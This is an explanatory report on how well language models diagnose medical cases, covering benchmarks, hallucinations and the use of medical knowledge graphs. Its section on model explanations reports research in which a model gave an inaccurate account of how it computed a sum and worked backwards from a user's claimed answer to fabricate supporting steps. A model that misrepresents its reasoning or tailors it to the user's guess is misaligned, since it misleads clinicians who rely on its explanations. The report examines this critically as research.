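*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 333 cases written by clinicians, with a separate language model playing the patient. The model under test had to gather information itself, with 32 turns in which to ask questions, order tests and record a diagnosis. The study tested the newest models of any covered here, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly, and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%. But a model passed a case only if it also asked about every topic the clinicians considered essential, completed every required action and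 broke none of the case's rules. Opus 5 passed the most cases, 29.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3%.

Those pass rates sound worse than they are, because passing a case means meeting every requirement. The median case has ten requirements, made up of the diagnosis, four essential topics and five required actions. A test-taker with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only 35% of such cases. No physicians took the test, so nobody knows what a good doctor would score.

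The separate scores are more informative. Opus 5 covered 90% of the essential topics but completed all the required actions in only 44% of cases. A model can therefore name Addison disease without ordering the cortisol test that would confirm it, and a study that grades only the diagnosis would count that as a success.

A model's accuracy on written summaries does not reliably predict its accuracy in conversation. GPT-5.4 was 13 percentage points more accurate when it could question the patient than when it got only an intake summary, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 64% to 29%. A hospital that compared the two models only on written cases would learn little about this difference.

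Models also seem weaker early in a case, though studies disagree on this. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 general-purpose models, up to GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 published cases that the researchers revealed in stages. Every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, though all of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information.

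That is hard to reconcile with o1's strong performance at triage, though the scoring probably explains part of the difference. In the emergency experiment, a list of possible diagnoses scored highly if it contained the right one. If a tired woman had Addison disease, a list that included it but left out depression, anaemia and thyroid disease would score well, but a grader judging whether the list was suitable could still fail it. Medical students graded the staged test, which had no physicians for comparison.

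Doctors also use what they see and hear, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared GPT-5.1 with 108 mostly early-career clinicians on simulated psychiatric interviews. The model read transcripts, while the clinicians also had audio and video. The model was right 72% of the time, and none of its differences from the clinicians' average was statistically significant.

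Models did less well on eye disease in *Evaluating multimodal large language models for differential diagnosis of high myopia*, where they had to tell whether severely short-sighted patients also had glaucoma. GPT-5.4, answering directly, got 65 of 100 cases right. It never diagnosed glaucoma in a patient without it, but it caught only 30% of the glaucoma cases.

Even in the test on real emergency patients in Boston, o1 read notes that clinicians had written after seeing the patients, and no one acted on its answers. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials that follow patients from the start.

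### What the mistakes look like

A score of 90% leaves open what happens in the other 10%. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, sort medical hallucinations into types and give examples, most of which fit under four headings:

- Invented facts, such as recommending "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist.
- Invented references, such as citing a guideline or a clinical trial that nobody ever published.
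- Wrong inference, such as diagnosing pneumonia when the laboratory results point away from it.
- Missed context, such as prescribing amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy.

Hallucination rates vary widely between models. Seven annotators with medical training checked answers from five models on 20 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 22% when it suggested diagnoses and about 25% when it put the events of a case in order. For o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 0% on diagnosis and at most 0.5% on the other tasks. The annotators often disagreed about the type of error, so the breakdown by type is less certain than the differences between models.

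Leaving out context can be the hardest error to see, because every sentence in the answer may be true. One case report described a man with weak legs, bleeding gums, bruises and two teeth that had fallen out. GPT-4o produced a sensible timeline but left out his stomach bypass operation six years earlier, which one annotator called crucial to the diagnosis. Two other annotators of the same timeline complained only about dates.

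A model can also repeat an error already in the notes. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 300 fictional scenarios resembling clinical notes, with a made-up detail such as a non-existent test. According to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, six chatbots gave inaccurate information between 50% and 82% of the time. A warning that some details might be wrong cut the average from 66% to 44%. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later study of nine models and more than a million prompts, which found that the models could still repeat false claims in realistic hospital notes.

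To test whether models invent references, researchers give a model a paper's title and ask for its PubMed address, or give the PubMed number and ask for the title. The number is arbitrary, so medical understanding does not help. Unless the model memorized which number belongs to which paper during training, it can only invent an answer in the right format.

It is unclear how often current models invent references in diagnostic answers, because the rates that Kim and colleagues report combine this error with others. A GP can easily catch an invented reference by looking it up, but needs longer to discover that a real paper does not support the claim.

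Errors of inference may matter most in judging whether knowledge graphs can help. In an updated analysis of 11 models, Kim and colleagues report that physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. A knowledge graph that only supplied correct facts would therefore address roughly a third of these errors, though it could address more if its relations also helped the model reason.

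Training a model on medical text did not prevent hallucination. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 77% of the time, compared with 51% for models specialised in medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 88%, and more than 97% when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. Many medical models are much smaller than the general ones, so the gap does not show that medical training increases hallucination.

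Clinicians do encounter these errors, but Kim and colleagues' survey is weak evidence of how often. It reports that 91.8% of 70 clinicians had encountered medical hallucinations, but no whole number out of 70 gives that percentage. The figure does match 56 out of 61, and 61 people answered a related question about correctness. In an earlier account of the survey, only 37 people had encountered hallucinations, and just 23 of the 75 participants were physicians. Most of the rest were researchers or data analysts. The more useful finding may be that 51 people, or 85%, responded to hallucinations by checking the answer against another source.

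### Why the model's explanation is not a record

A doctor who doubts an answer will naturally ask the model for its reasons, and the reply will usually look good. In the Science paper's experiment with teaching cases, two physicians scored written reasoning on a ten-point scale of how well it documents a diagnosis. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers. Senior physicians got full marks on 28 of 80, and trainees on 16 of 72. But the scale measures the quality of the write-up, and a good write-up can be a poor description of what produced the answer. This is how the two come apart:

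1. The model computes its answer through internal activity, most of which never appears as words.
2. When the doctor asks why, the model generates new text from the conversation so far. It has no written log of the earlier computation to copy from.
3. Its training favours explanations like those that people write and approve of. The textbook reasons for Addison disease are therefore likely to appear whether or not they drove the answer.
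4. Nothing compares the explanation with the earlier computation. The doctor sees the same text if they match and if they don't.

The Anthropic researchers who traced the preeclampsia case in Claude 3.5 Haiku also found that the model misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one route estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel route worked out that the last digit had to be 5. The model correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

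In another test, they gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model wrote out steps leading to the user's answer, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from that answer to choose an intermediate value. If a GP writes "I think she's depressed, do you agree?", a model could work backwards from that diagnosis in the same way to produce reasons for it.

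Newer models, starting with o1, write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates its answer partly from that text, which makes the text closer to a record of how it reached the answer. The text can still leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a diagnosis the GP suggested.

Doctors' explanations can also be reconstructions, because a doctor may match a patient to an illness script at once and find the reasons afterwards. It would therefore be unfair to reject models because their explanations are partly reconstructed. It makes sense to check the reasons given by either against the patient and the medical literature. A clinician can confirm from the woman's blood results in seconds that her potassium is high, but the claim that high potassium is typical of Addison disease needs a source outside the model.

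### Why the errors are hard to spot

*Artificial Authority*, a review from the Mayo Clinic (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), warns that models may present wrong conclusions "with polished fluency and authoritative tone". By contrast, a colleague who is guessing will often sound unsure. Medical hallucinations also tend to use the right terms and follow an apparently coherent argument, so it takes expertise to notice them. The doctors with most to gain from a suggestion, such as a GP who has never seen a case of Addison disease, are therefore often the least able to tell that it is wrong.

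A model's stated confidence can also mislead. Fang and colleagues compared two models on the same case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. GPT-6 Astra gave a specific diagnosis with low confidence. A small model, Qwen3-4B, produced garbled sentences and then gave a vaguer diagnosis with high confidence. Both passed. A single case proves little, but a doctor who relied on stated confidence would have preferred Qwen3-4B's worse answer.

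A model can also give different answers to the same question. It usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and a different word early on can lead to a different diagnosis. Yang and colleagues tested every model on every case four times. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 36% to 48% between rounds. The seven models' agreement scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, was also the most consistent.

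Products built on these models still give inconsistent diagnoses after two years of progress. Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina, which combines several OpenAI models, twice on the same 150 cases. In 22 cases (15%), only one of the two runs got the diagnosis right.

A GP who asks once sees only one of these answers and has no sign that the next might differ. Asking again, or asking another model, would expose some of the errors but not the ones that models share. All five AI systems in the Polish study missed the same eight diagnoses, and in seven of those cases every physician who saw the case missed it too. The reference diagnosis may have been wrong in some of these cases, but a doctor who relied on agreement between models would have had no warning.

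### Which worries hold up

The evidence no longer supports the belief that general-purpose models are poor at naming a diagnosis from a written description, or DocCheck's advice never to use them for a differential diagnosis. Physicians who worry about improper diagnosis are right that models make mistakes, but most physicians working alone made more on these tests.

The evidence better supports the complaints about hallucinations and inconsistent performance that epocrates heard from clinicians who already use AI. Hallucination rates have fallen steeply in the best models, but doctors still cannot identify the remaining errors from the wording of an answer or the model's explanation of its reasoning. Physicians also have good reason to want validation before they rely on a tool, because the studies here used written cases, simulated patients and old records, and don't show what happens to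 patients when doctors use the answers.

If a model already names the right disease in nine out of ten written cases, and most of its remaining errors are in reasoning, the facts in a knowledge graph can improve its accuracy only a little. They could help more with justification, by giving the GP something to check that did not come from the model.

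## What does a medical knowledge graph contain, and who keeps it correct?

The largest medical knowledge graphs consist mostly of names and definitions. Facts that link diseases to their signs make up a much smaller part and are most detailed for rare diseases. "Expert-maintained" can mean that a specialist checked each fact or that software copied the facts from something specialists wrote.

### The main resources

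The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links medical vocabularies so that software can treat "high potassium" in one and "hyperkalaemia" in another as the same concept. Many hospitals use coded terms from SNOMED CT, one of these vocabularies, in their electronic records. SNOMED CT belongs to a non-profit, SNOMED International, which had 48 member countries and territories at the end of 2023.

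The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a vocabulary of the abnormalities that diseases cause, arranged in a hierarchy from general to specific. An international consortium maintains it and publishes annotations that each link a disease to a finding. Orphanet, the rare-disease database that the earlier Addison triples came from, describes its diseases in HPO terms. It is based at Inserm, France's medical research institute. PrimeKG is a research graph that a Harvard group built by merging about 20 existing databases and published in 2023.

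The UMLS figures below come from NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). The size of SNOMED CT comes from Te Whatu Ora, New Zealand's public health service, and the HPO class count comes from OBO Foundry (2026), which monitors biomedical ontologies. The Orphanet count comes from *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2021* (Köhler, Gargano and colleagues, 2020) and has probably grown since.

| Resource | Size | Updates | Purpose |
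|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 3.53 million concepts from 195 vocabularies | Twice a year | Translating between vocabularies |
| SNOMED CT | Over 350,000 concepts | Monthly | Recording and retrieving clinical data |
| HPO | About 22,000 classes, a tenth of them borrowed | Several times a year | Describing patients' abnormalities, mainly for genetic diagnosis |
| Orphanet annotations | 96,612 links for 3,956 diseases | Yearly for its map to SNOMED CT | Describing rare diseases |
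| PrimeKG | About 130,000 nodes and 4 million edges | No fixed schedule | Research on diseases and drugs |

Here are some real triples:

| Concept | Relation | Concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laparoscopic emergency appendectomy | is a | Procedure | SNOMED CT |
| Laparoscopic emergency appendectomy | priority | Emergency | SNOMED CT |
| Marfan syndrome | has finding | Aortic aneurysm | HPO |
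| Hydrolethalus syndrome | has finding (3 of 56 patients) | Brachydactyly | HPO |

Brachydactyly means short fingers or toes, and hydrolethalus syndrome is a rare, usually fatal malformation. Only the two HPO triples would help with a diagnosis.

### Why a coding vocabulary is not evidence

SNOMED International says SNOMED CT is meant to encode the meanings used in health information. The relations in SNOMED CT therefore define concepts, and a definition has to hold in every case. Being an emergency can be part of the definition of an emergency appendectomy because it is always true. Darkened skin cannot be part of the definition of Addison disease because some patients don't have it, even though it is one of the first things a doctor should look for.

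Classifications for statistics and billing are even less suited to diagnosis. SNOMED International also maintains a map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, to support statistical and administrative reporting. A patient gets a code after a doctor has made the diagnosis. Two patients with Addison disease can get the same code even if the disease has darkened only one patient's skin, and the code does not show which test confirmed the diagnosis.

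SNOMED International's corrections are also mostly about meaning. Its *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026) retired "end-stage renal disease" as outdated and replaced it with "chronic kidney disease stage 5". It also retired "gender identity disorder", because clinicians now distinguish a person's identity, which is not a disease, from distress about it. The *SNOMED CT May 2026 International Edition* (2026) had redefined obesity as excess fat rather than excess weight. Such changes keep records consistent, but they don't describe how to recognise kidney failure.

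Researchers who use these vocabularies for diagnosis have to adapt them. Gao and co-workers built their diagnostic graph from the curated vocabularies in UMLS, and one physician reviewed the 270 types of relation in UMLS and chose the 107 most relevant to diagnosis. The physician kept "causative agent of", for example, but dropped "inverse isa", which only restates the hierarchy in reverse.

### What "expert-maintained" means

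In 2020, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) had 108,580 annotations for diseases listed in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. Köhler and colleagues report that the HPO team curated 14,695 of them (13.5%) and that software mined the other 93,885 from OMIM's clinical summaries. Experts wrote those summaries, but the software could still misread a phrase or miss a qualification. The curated annotations more often include the age at which a finding appears or how many patients have it.

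Specialists review the terms themselves closely. To revise the seizure terms in HPO, epilepsy experts held a week-long workshop in 2018 and then met online every two weeks for a year. They found one misplaced term, for a seizure that starts in one part of the brain and spreads to both sides. It was listed under seizures that start on both sides at once, so a program looking for focal-onset seizures would have missed it. The group moved the term, and the revised seizure branch has 347 terms.

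UMLS and PrimeKG are built mainly by merging other sources. PrimeKG's builders relied on experts elsewhere to check the facts and used software to combine them, including by grouping diseases with similar names. Merging can introduce errors, such as treating two related diseases as one, and can lose information. PrimeKG takes its links between diseases and findings from HPO but leaves out the frequencies, so a finding in 3 of 56 patients looks the same as one in nearly all of them. Fewer than one in twenty of PrimeKG's edges link a disease to a finding. Most record which proteins a tissue produces or which drugs interact.

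Language models can also build the graph. *Mapis* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one for polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder. Software split an international guideline and research papers into chunks, a model extracted concepts and relations from each chunk, and software merged the results. The paper calls the graph authoritative, but that is true only of its sources, because extraction can introduce errors. For example, a model that reads "not associated with" as "associated with" adds a false triple that cites a reliable source. A language model also extracted most of the graph that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

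Language models now help maintain expert resources as well. *Using GPT-4 to annotate the severity of all phenotypic abnormalities* reports that GPT-4 scored the severity of each abnormality in HPO with high accuracy. This may be a sensible use of a model, because experts would need a long time to score thousands of terms. But a doctor who sees such a score in a "curated" graph should be able to tell that a model produced it.

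HPO already does something like this for its translations. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* explains that each translated term has a status of "candidate", "under review" or "official". If the English label changes, the translation automatically returns to "candidate" until a person checks it again. If a graph did the same for links between diseases and findings, doctors could tell checked facts from suggestions.

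None of this gives an error rate. The release notes for SNOMED CT list corrections and refer to "known issues" that the editors understand but have not yet fixed. They don't show how many errors remain. Estimating that would require checking a random sample of triples against their sources, separately for hand-checked, mined and model-extracted facts. Until someone does this, the ranking of these methods by reliability is a reasonable guess.

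### What diagnosis needs and graphs often lack

A doctor can suggest a disease from a list of findings, but to rank it against others, the doctor needs to know how common each disease is and how often it causes each finding.

Orphanet is a strong source for how often each finding occurs in a disease. It classes findings as obligatory, very frequent, frequent, occasional, very rare or excluded. Brachydactyly (short fingers), for example, is rare in hydrolethalus syndrome, but HPO links it to 484 other diseases, and in most of those nearly every patient has it. Without frequencies, a program would count short fingers as equally good evidence for all of these diseases.

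HPO annotations don't include how common a disease is. Orphanet publishes prevalence estimates separately, and a graph includes them only if its builder adds them. Because HPO and Orphanet concentrate on rare diseases, a graph built from them would have a detailed record of Addison disease but much less on depression or ordinary anaemia, which are far more likely to explain five months of tiredness.

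An annotation in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) can include an age of onset, but that does not show whether symptoms build up over months or appear overnight. A triple that records only "high potassium" covers both a slightly raised level, which can wait for a repeat test, and a very high one, which is an emergency. Severity also often depends on the patient as well as the finding.

Orphanet's "excluded" class can express findings that count against a disease. For example, it could mark darkened skin as excluded for adrenal failure that starts in the pituitary gland. Most graphs contain few such facts, and a missing link usually means only that nobody added one. A program that treats a missing link as evidence against a disease would rule out diseases because their records are incomplete.

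Doctors diagnose polycystic ovary syndrome when a patient has at least two of three features (excess male hormones, irregular periods and a typical ultrasound picture) and they have excluded other causes. Three separate triples cannot express "two of three". The system built by He and colleagues has that rule in its program and uses the graph for details such as thresholds. But the follicle threshold for a polycystic ovary rose from 12 in the original 2003 criteria to 20 in the 2023 guideline. A graph extracted from old papers and the new guideline could contain both numbers, and without dates a model would have no good reason to choose one.

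### Gaps and stale facts

The size of a graph is a poor guide to whether it covers what a doctor would write down. UMLS was already very large in 2014, but a comparison from that year, cited by Köhler and colleagues, found that its vocabularies covered only about 35% of the concepts in HPO. NLM later closed that gap by adding HPO to UMLS.

HPO has gaps too. Clinicians at the company behind SimulConsult, a diagnostic program, collect useful findings from the literature. When they checked the 5,043 findings in the software, excluding genes, 2,115 (42%) had no HPO term. Many of these were laboratory results or findings in diseases that are not genetic. By its 2024 paper, the HPO team had added 532 of them and planned to add most of the rest. In 2020, HPO had terms for only 48 autoantibodies, the antibodies against a patient's own tissues that help identify autoimmune diseases. French hospital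 networks and a European one have since helped add more than 200.

Coverage of diseases is also uneven. Researchers have described more than 485 inherited disorders of the immune system, but by 2024 a European project had revised the annotations of 109 of them.

Even well-kept resources pass on old information, because each is updated only after the one it copies from. SNOMED International retired "end-stage renal disease" on 1 June 2026. NLM had released that spring's UMLS on 4 May, so any graph built from it kept the old concept until at least the next release. Some add-ons are much further behind. NLM's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition*, offers the November 2026 edition alongside a nursing map from 2018 and a set of nursing terms that still depends on the July 2021 edition.

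A retired name does little harm if software can follow the link to its replacement. A change in medical knowledge, such as a new threshold or a newly discovered association, is harder to handle because it can make an old triple wrong without anyone noticing.

### What upkeep costs

SNOMED International's *2023 Annual Report* shows income of about $13.2 million and operating costs of about $13.8 million. The costs come to roughly $40 a year per concept, though they also include software, training and events. This money maintains a vocabulary, which is easier to keep up to date than evidence. Editors can settle what "obesity" means, but the estimated share of Addison patients with high potassium could change with every good new study.

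HPO depends heavily on contributors. Between September 2020 and its 2024 paper, 177 people opened 3,715 requests or reports on its public tracker, and the consortium added 2,239 terms and about 49,000 annotations. Experts also gave their time in workshops, including one where 40 people spent a day on terms for mood disorders. This works well where specialists care about a group of diseases, but it also means that a graph's quality can depend more on its contributors' enthusiasm than on patients' needs.

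Doctors could also update the graph as they work. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DIAGLINK* that static graphs cannot keep up with medicine, and built a system in which physicians add new knowledge while they diagnose. The software checks the additions for duplicates and validates them before they enter the graph. This could spread the work and shorten the delay, but a busy doctor who adds a fact between patients does not examine it as closely as an epilepsy panel that meets for a year. Such a graph would need to record who added each fact and whether anyone else had agreed.

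### The case for curation

Despite these faults, a curated graph has an advantage over a model's weights, because a doctor can look up a single fact and trace it to its source. The entry "Hydrolethalus syndrome, brachydactyly, 3 of 56" refers to a published study, which anyone can read and dispute. By 2024, HPO's annotations cited 9,573 PubMed papers.

Named people also take responsibility for the content, at least for the resource as a whole. Maria Braithwaite and Monica Harry approved the release notes for the May and June editions of SNOMED CT, which explain why the editors retired each group of concepts. But a doctor usually can't see who checked a particular triple, whereas Grossman's article names its author and reviewer. HPO comes closer to that, because anyone can report an error on its public tracker and follow the discussion.

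The strongest argument for a shared graph is that one correction can reach every tool that uses it. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* reports that almost all diagnostic tools in clinical genetics use HPO. When the epilepsy group moved the misfiled seizure, every tool that installed the new version got the correction, and no one had to persuade each developer separately. If a general-purpose model makes the same mistake, a hospital that only rents the model cannot retrain it. The model's developer can, but cannot be sure that retraining has removed the error or that it has not damaged something else.

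NLM keeps files of every concept and relation dropped from UMLS since 2004, and HPO has versioned its annotations since February 2022. If a patient sued over a missed diagnosis, a hospital that had recorded which version it used could use this history to show what the graph contained at the time of the diagnosis.

But mistakes in a shared graph spread to the tools that use it. Before the correction, every tool that relied on HPO's hierarchy had the same seizure term in the wrong place, so a doctor who compared two of them would not have noticed the error. A false triple that someone planted deliberately would spread the same way.

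## How does a model use a graph to reach a diagnosis?

A graph holds general facts about diseases, which a system must connect to a particular patient. Most systems do this in seven steps. Software finds the clinical findings in the patient's note, matches each one to a concept in the graph, retrieves the facts around those concepts, ranks them and writes out the highest-ranked ones as text. The language model then generates an answer from the note and the facts, and the software attaches the facts to the answer so that a doctor can check them. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can lead to a wrong diagnosis even if the graph is correct.

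### A worked example

Here is an invented example, with invented numbers. A graph holds 1,000 diseases, and a GP has written a short note about the woman with Addison disease:

> 41-year-old woman, tired for five months. Looks tanned. Na 127, K 6.1.

The software should find four concepts in the note: fatigue, hyperpigmentation, low sodium (Na) and high potassium (K). It then scores each disease by adding up the weights of those findings that the graph links to it. A finding linked to n diseases has a weight of ln(1000/n), where ln is the natural logarithm, so findings linked to fewer diseases count for more.

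| Finding | Diseases with a link (n) | Weight | Addison disease | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 400 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hyperpigmentation | 20 | 3.91 | 3.91 | no link |
| Low sodium | 50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| High potassium | 25 | 3.69 | 3.69 | no link |
| Total, before rounding | | | 11.51 | 3.91 |

The weight measures how much a finding narrows the list. Fatigue leaves 400 of the 1,000 diseases, so it shortens the list by a factor of 2.5, while hyperpigmentation leaves 20 and shortens it by a factor of 50. The program uses the logarithms of these factors so that it can add instead of multiply. *Clinical phenotype-based gene prioritization* describes a similar weight for ranking genes, called information content, which is lower for findings linked to more genes.

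The total is useful for ranking diseases, but it is not a probability. The four factors multiply to 100,000, which makes no sense for a list of 1,000 diseases. The sum treats the findings as independent evidence, but in Addison disease a shortage of the same hormones causes both the low sodium and the high potassium.

If the matcher recognises "tired" and "Na 127" but misses "tanned" and "K 6.1", Addison disease drops to 3.91 and ties with heart failure, although every fact in the graph is still correct. If the matcher had missed only one, Addison disease would have scored at least 7.60, nearly twice as much as heart failure. A more sophisticated ranking might not help. A program that took prevalence into account would break the tie in favour of the wrong diagnosis, because heart failure is far more common than Addison disease.

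### Finding the findings and matching them

Misses like "tanned" are common. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (2026) describes a system that picks out patients' abnormalities and codes them as HPO terms. Reviewers examined 271 findings the system missed, and only 3% were clearly documented terms. Most of the others were in the note but worded indirectly, and some examination findings were not in the note at all.

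The paper attributes these misses to the way clinicians write rather than to the extraction. The effect on the patient is the same either way, because the graph cannot connect "tanned" to Addison disease until something converts it to "hyperpigmentation". A simple safeguard would be to show the doctor the matched findings before the search starts. A GP who saw only "fatigue" and "low sodium" would probably notice that two findings were missing.

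The software also has to work out whether a finding applies to this patient. If it only looks for medical terms, it will search the graph for drug allergies after reading "no known drug allergies" and for heart failure after reading "mother had heart failure."

Matching a phrase to a graph usually means choosing a code for it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, match phrases in notes to SNOMED CT. When the models had to produce codes from memory, 18% to 54% of the codes were invalid. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were mostly abbreviations for blood tests, such as WBC (white blood cells) and HCO3 (bicarbonate), the same kind of shorthand as "K 6.1".

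Invented codes are fairly easy to catch because SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit that software can calculate from the other digits. In most settings, that digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes. Letting the model choose from codes that software has retrieved also helps, and it cut GPT-5.2's share of retired codes from over 4% to 0.6%. But a real code for the wrong concept passes the check, and everything the graph then returns will be about the wrong finding.

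### Retrieving and ranking the facts

Each relation the search follows from a matched concept is a hop, and a chain of hops is a path. One hop might lead from high potassium to Addison disease, and a second to a cause of that disease. The number of paths grows very fast with each hop. If every concept had 50 neighbours, a single finding would have 2,500 two-hop paths and 6.25 million four-hop paths. *TTFT-Aware Graph Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that simple searches become unmanageable beyond four hops, and proposes an index of distances so the software can skip routes that lead nowhere.

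Even a one-hop search can return too many results if it starts from a common concept. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, found that expanding without a limit from the best-connected concepts in PrimeKG produced millions of rows. They capped the number of neighbours, and the problem has since been fixed in the database. A cap is sensible, but it can discard the right answer. If the software kept only 100 of the 400 diseases linked to fatigue, it might leave out Addison disease.

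Many of the facts that remain will be true but irrelevant. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) argues that the wide scope of general biomedical graphs adds noise to diagnostic reasoning, so it builds a smaller one from the decision trees in medical textbooks. A fact can also be relevant to the disease but not to the patient. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) addresses this by storing the conditions under which a relation holds and using the relation only if the patient meets them. This would let a graph record that adrenal failure darkens the skin unless the pituitary gland is the cause.

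Software can rank facts with a fixed formula (as in the worked example), by how closely their wording matches the note, or with a trained network. Some systems use a language model instead. *VeriLLMed* (2026), a tool for finding errors in medical models' reasoning, first searches the graph for the shortest paths between a patient's findings and the correct diagnosis. A language model then removes the paths that are clinically irrelevant to the case. This is a reasonable use of a model, but the model's parametric knowledge then affects which facts the doctor sees, even if every fact comes from a curated source.

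### Turning facts into an answer

A language model reads text, so the software has to write out the selected facts, for example as the triple "Addison disease → has finding → high potassium". The layout can affect the answer. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes an experiment in which two GPT models answered questions less accurately when given shuffled triples instead of connected paths. The software can also lose information at this step, such as how often a finding occurs or who checked the fact.

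The model then reads the facts alongside the original note, so it may make up for earlier mistakes. In the tied example, a good model would probably see "tanned" and "K 6.1" in the note and diagnose Addison disease anyway. The GP would get the right diagnosis, but the attached facts would be about fatigue and low sodium, which support heart failure equally well. *AdaPath* (2026) describes something similar in biomedical question answering, where a model can often answer from prior knowledge if the question describes the mechanism in detail, even when the search missed the relevant triples.

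The model can also misuse good facts or be misled by poor ones. In the *AdaPath* study, nine biomedical experts rated the reasoning behind answers to ten questions. They rated an existing graph-search method lower than a model that reasoned step by step without a graph. Ten questions are too few to be conclusive, but the paper suggests that paths through a graph can make reasoning worse when they stray from the mechanism the question is about.

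Finally, the software attaches to the diagnosis either every fact it gave the model or only those the model cites. The second list is easier for a doctor to follow but depends on the model choosing its citations well.

### DR.KNOWS: a system tested on hospital notes

DR.KNOWS (short for Diagnostic Reasoning Knowledge Graph System) is the system that supplied the path to a drug allergy for a patient without one. Gao and co-workers built it on the relations that a physician had selected from UMLS. It works like this:

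1. Two existing programs pick out the medical concepts in a note.
2. The system retrieves each concept's direct neighbours in the graph.
3. A neural network represents each concept as a list of numbers, based on its name and its neighbours.
4. Another part of the network scores each path against the text of the note and the other concepts in it. The aim is to reward paths that add something relevant and to mark down those that add nothing or contradict the note.
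5. The system keeps the highest-scoring concepts and looks one hop further from them. If it finds no suitable diagnosis, the path stops where it is.
6. The best paths go into a prompt, which asks the language model for its top three direct and indirect diagnoses and its reasoning.

Uninformative concepts get a low weight, as in the worked example. The UMLS concept for "recent", for instance, seldom leads to a disease. But the system learns most of its scoring from notes with known diagnoses, so a doctor can check whether a path is true, though not why it scored higher than another.

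The researchers used two sets of daily progress notes. One had 1,005 notes from intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with diagnoses marked by annotators. The other had 4,815 notes from all kinds of departments in the University of Wisconsin health system, with diagnoses extracted by software.

A progress note has four parts: what the patient reports, what staff measured or observed, the doctor's assessment, and the plan. The task was to predict the diagnoses listed in the plan. For the tests with language models, the researchers used only the patient's report and the doctor's assessment, because one of the models could read only about 512 word pieces. This left out the part with most of the laboratory values, so the potassium result in the worked example might never have reached the system. Because the input already included the doctor's assessment, the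 test shows how well software can complete a doctor's list of problems, which is easier than diagnosing a new patient.

The first comparison left out the language model. The baseline was QuickUMLS, a program that lists the medical concepts in the text. The F-score combines the other two columns into one number out of 100.

| Notes | Method | Recorded diagnoses found | Suggestions that were correct | F-score |
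|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | QuickUMLS | 57% | 14% | 21 |
| Boston | DR.KNOWS | 37% | 19% | 25 |
| Wisconsin | QuickUMLS | 90% | 12% | 20 |
| Wisconsin | DR.KNOWS | 45% | 22% | 26 |

DR.KNOWS gave shorter and more accurate lists but missed more of the diagnoses, and about four in five of its suggestions were still wrong. The test counted only diagnoses that the graph could reach within two hops of a concept in the note. In the Wisconsin notes, more than 99% of the concepts in the diagnoses already appeared in the input, so that part of the test mostly measured how well a system could pick the right words out of the text.

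The second comparison tested language models on the Boston notes with and without the paths. The models were GPT-3.5 and three versions of T5, a much smaller Google model that the researchers trained further on the notes. The scores below measure how well the concepts in each model's answer matched those in the recorded diagnoses.

| Model | F-score without paths | F-score with paths |
|---|---|---|
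| T5, standard version | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples in the prompt | 21.0 | 26.0 |

The paths helped in every row, and most for GPT-3.5 with five examples. But T5 scored as well without a graph as GPT-3.5 did with one, so training a small model on the hospital's own notes helped about as much as the paths. The comparison doesn't show that the medical facts caused the improvement. The network that chose the paths had learned from similar notes which diagnoses doctors tend to record, and each path ends in a candidate diagnosis. GPT-3.5 might have improved as much if the researchers had given it only the candidates, without the relations leading to them. Testing that would separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the network's training.

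Two medical professionals, trained by two senior physicians, then judged GPT-3.5's written reasoning on 92 notes. They strongly agreed with the reasoning in 51 cases with paths and 46 without, a difference of only five notes that the researchers report as statistically significant. The model left out diagnostic reasoning in 15 cases with paths and 9 without, which could be chance. So the paths may have made the reasoning slightly better, but there is no sign that they made it more complete.

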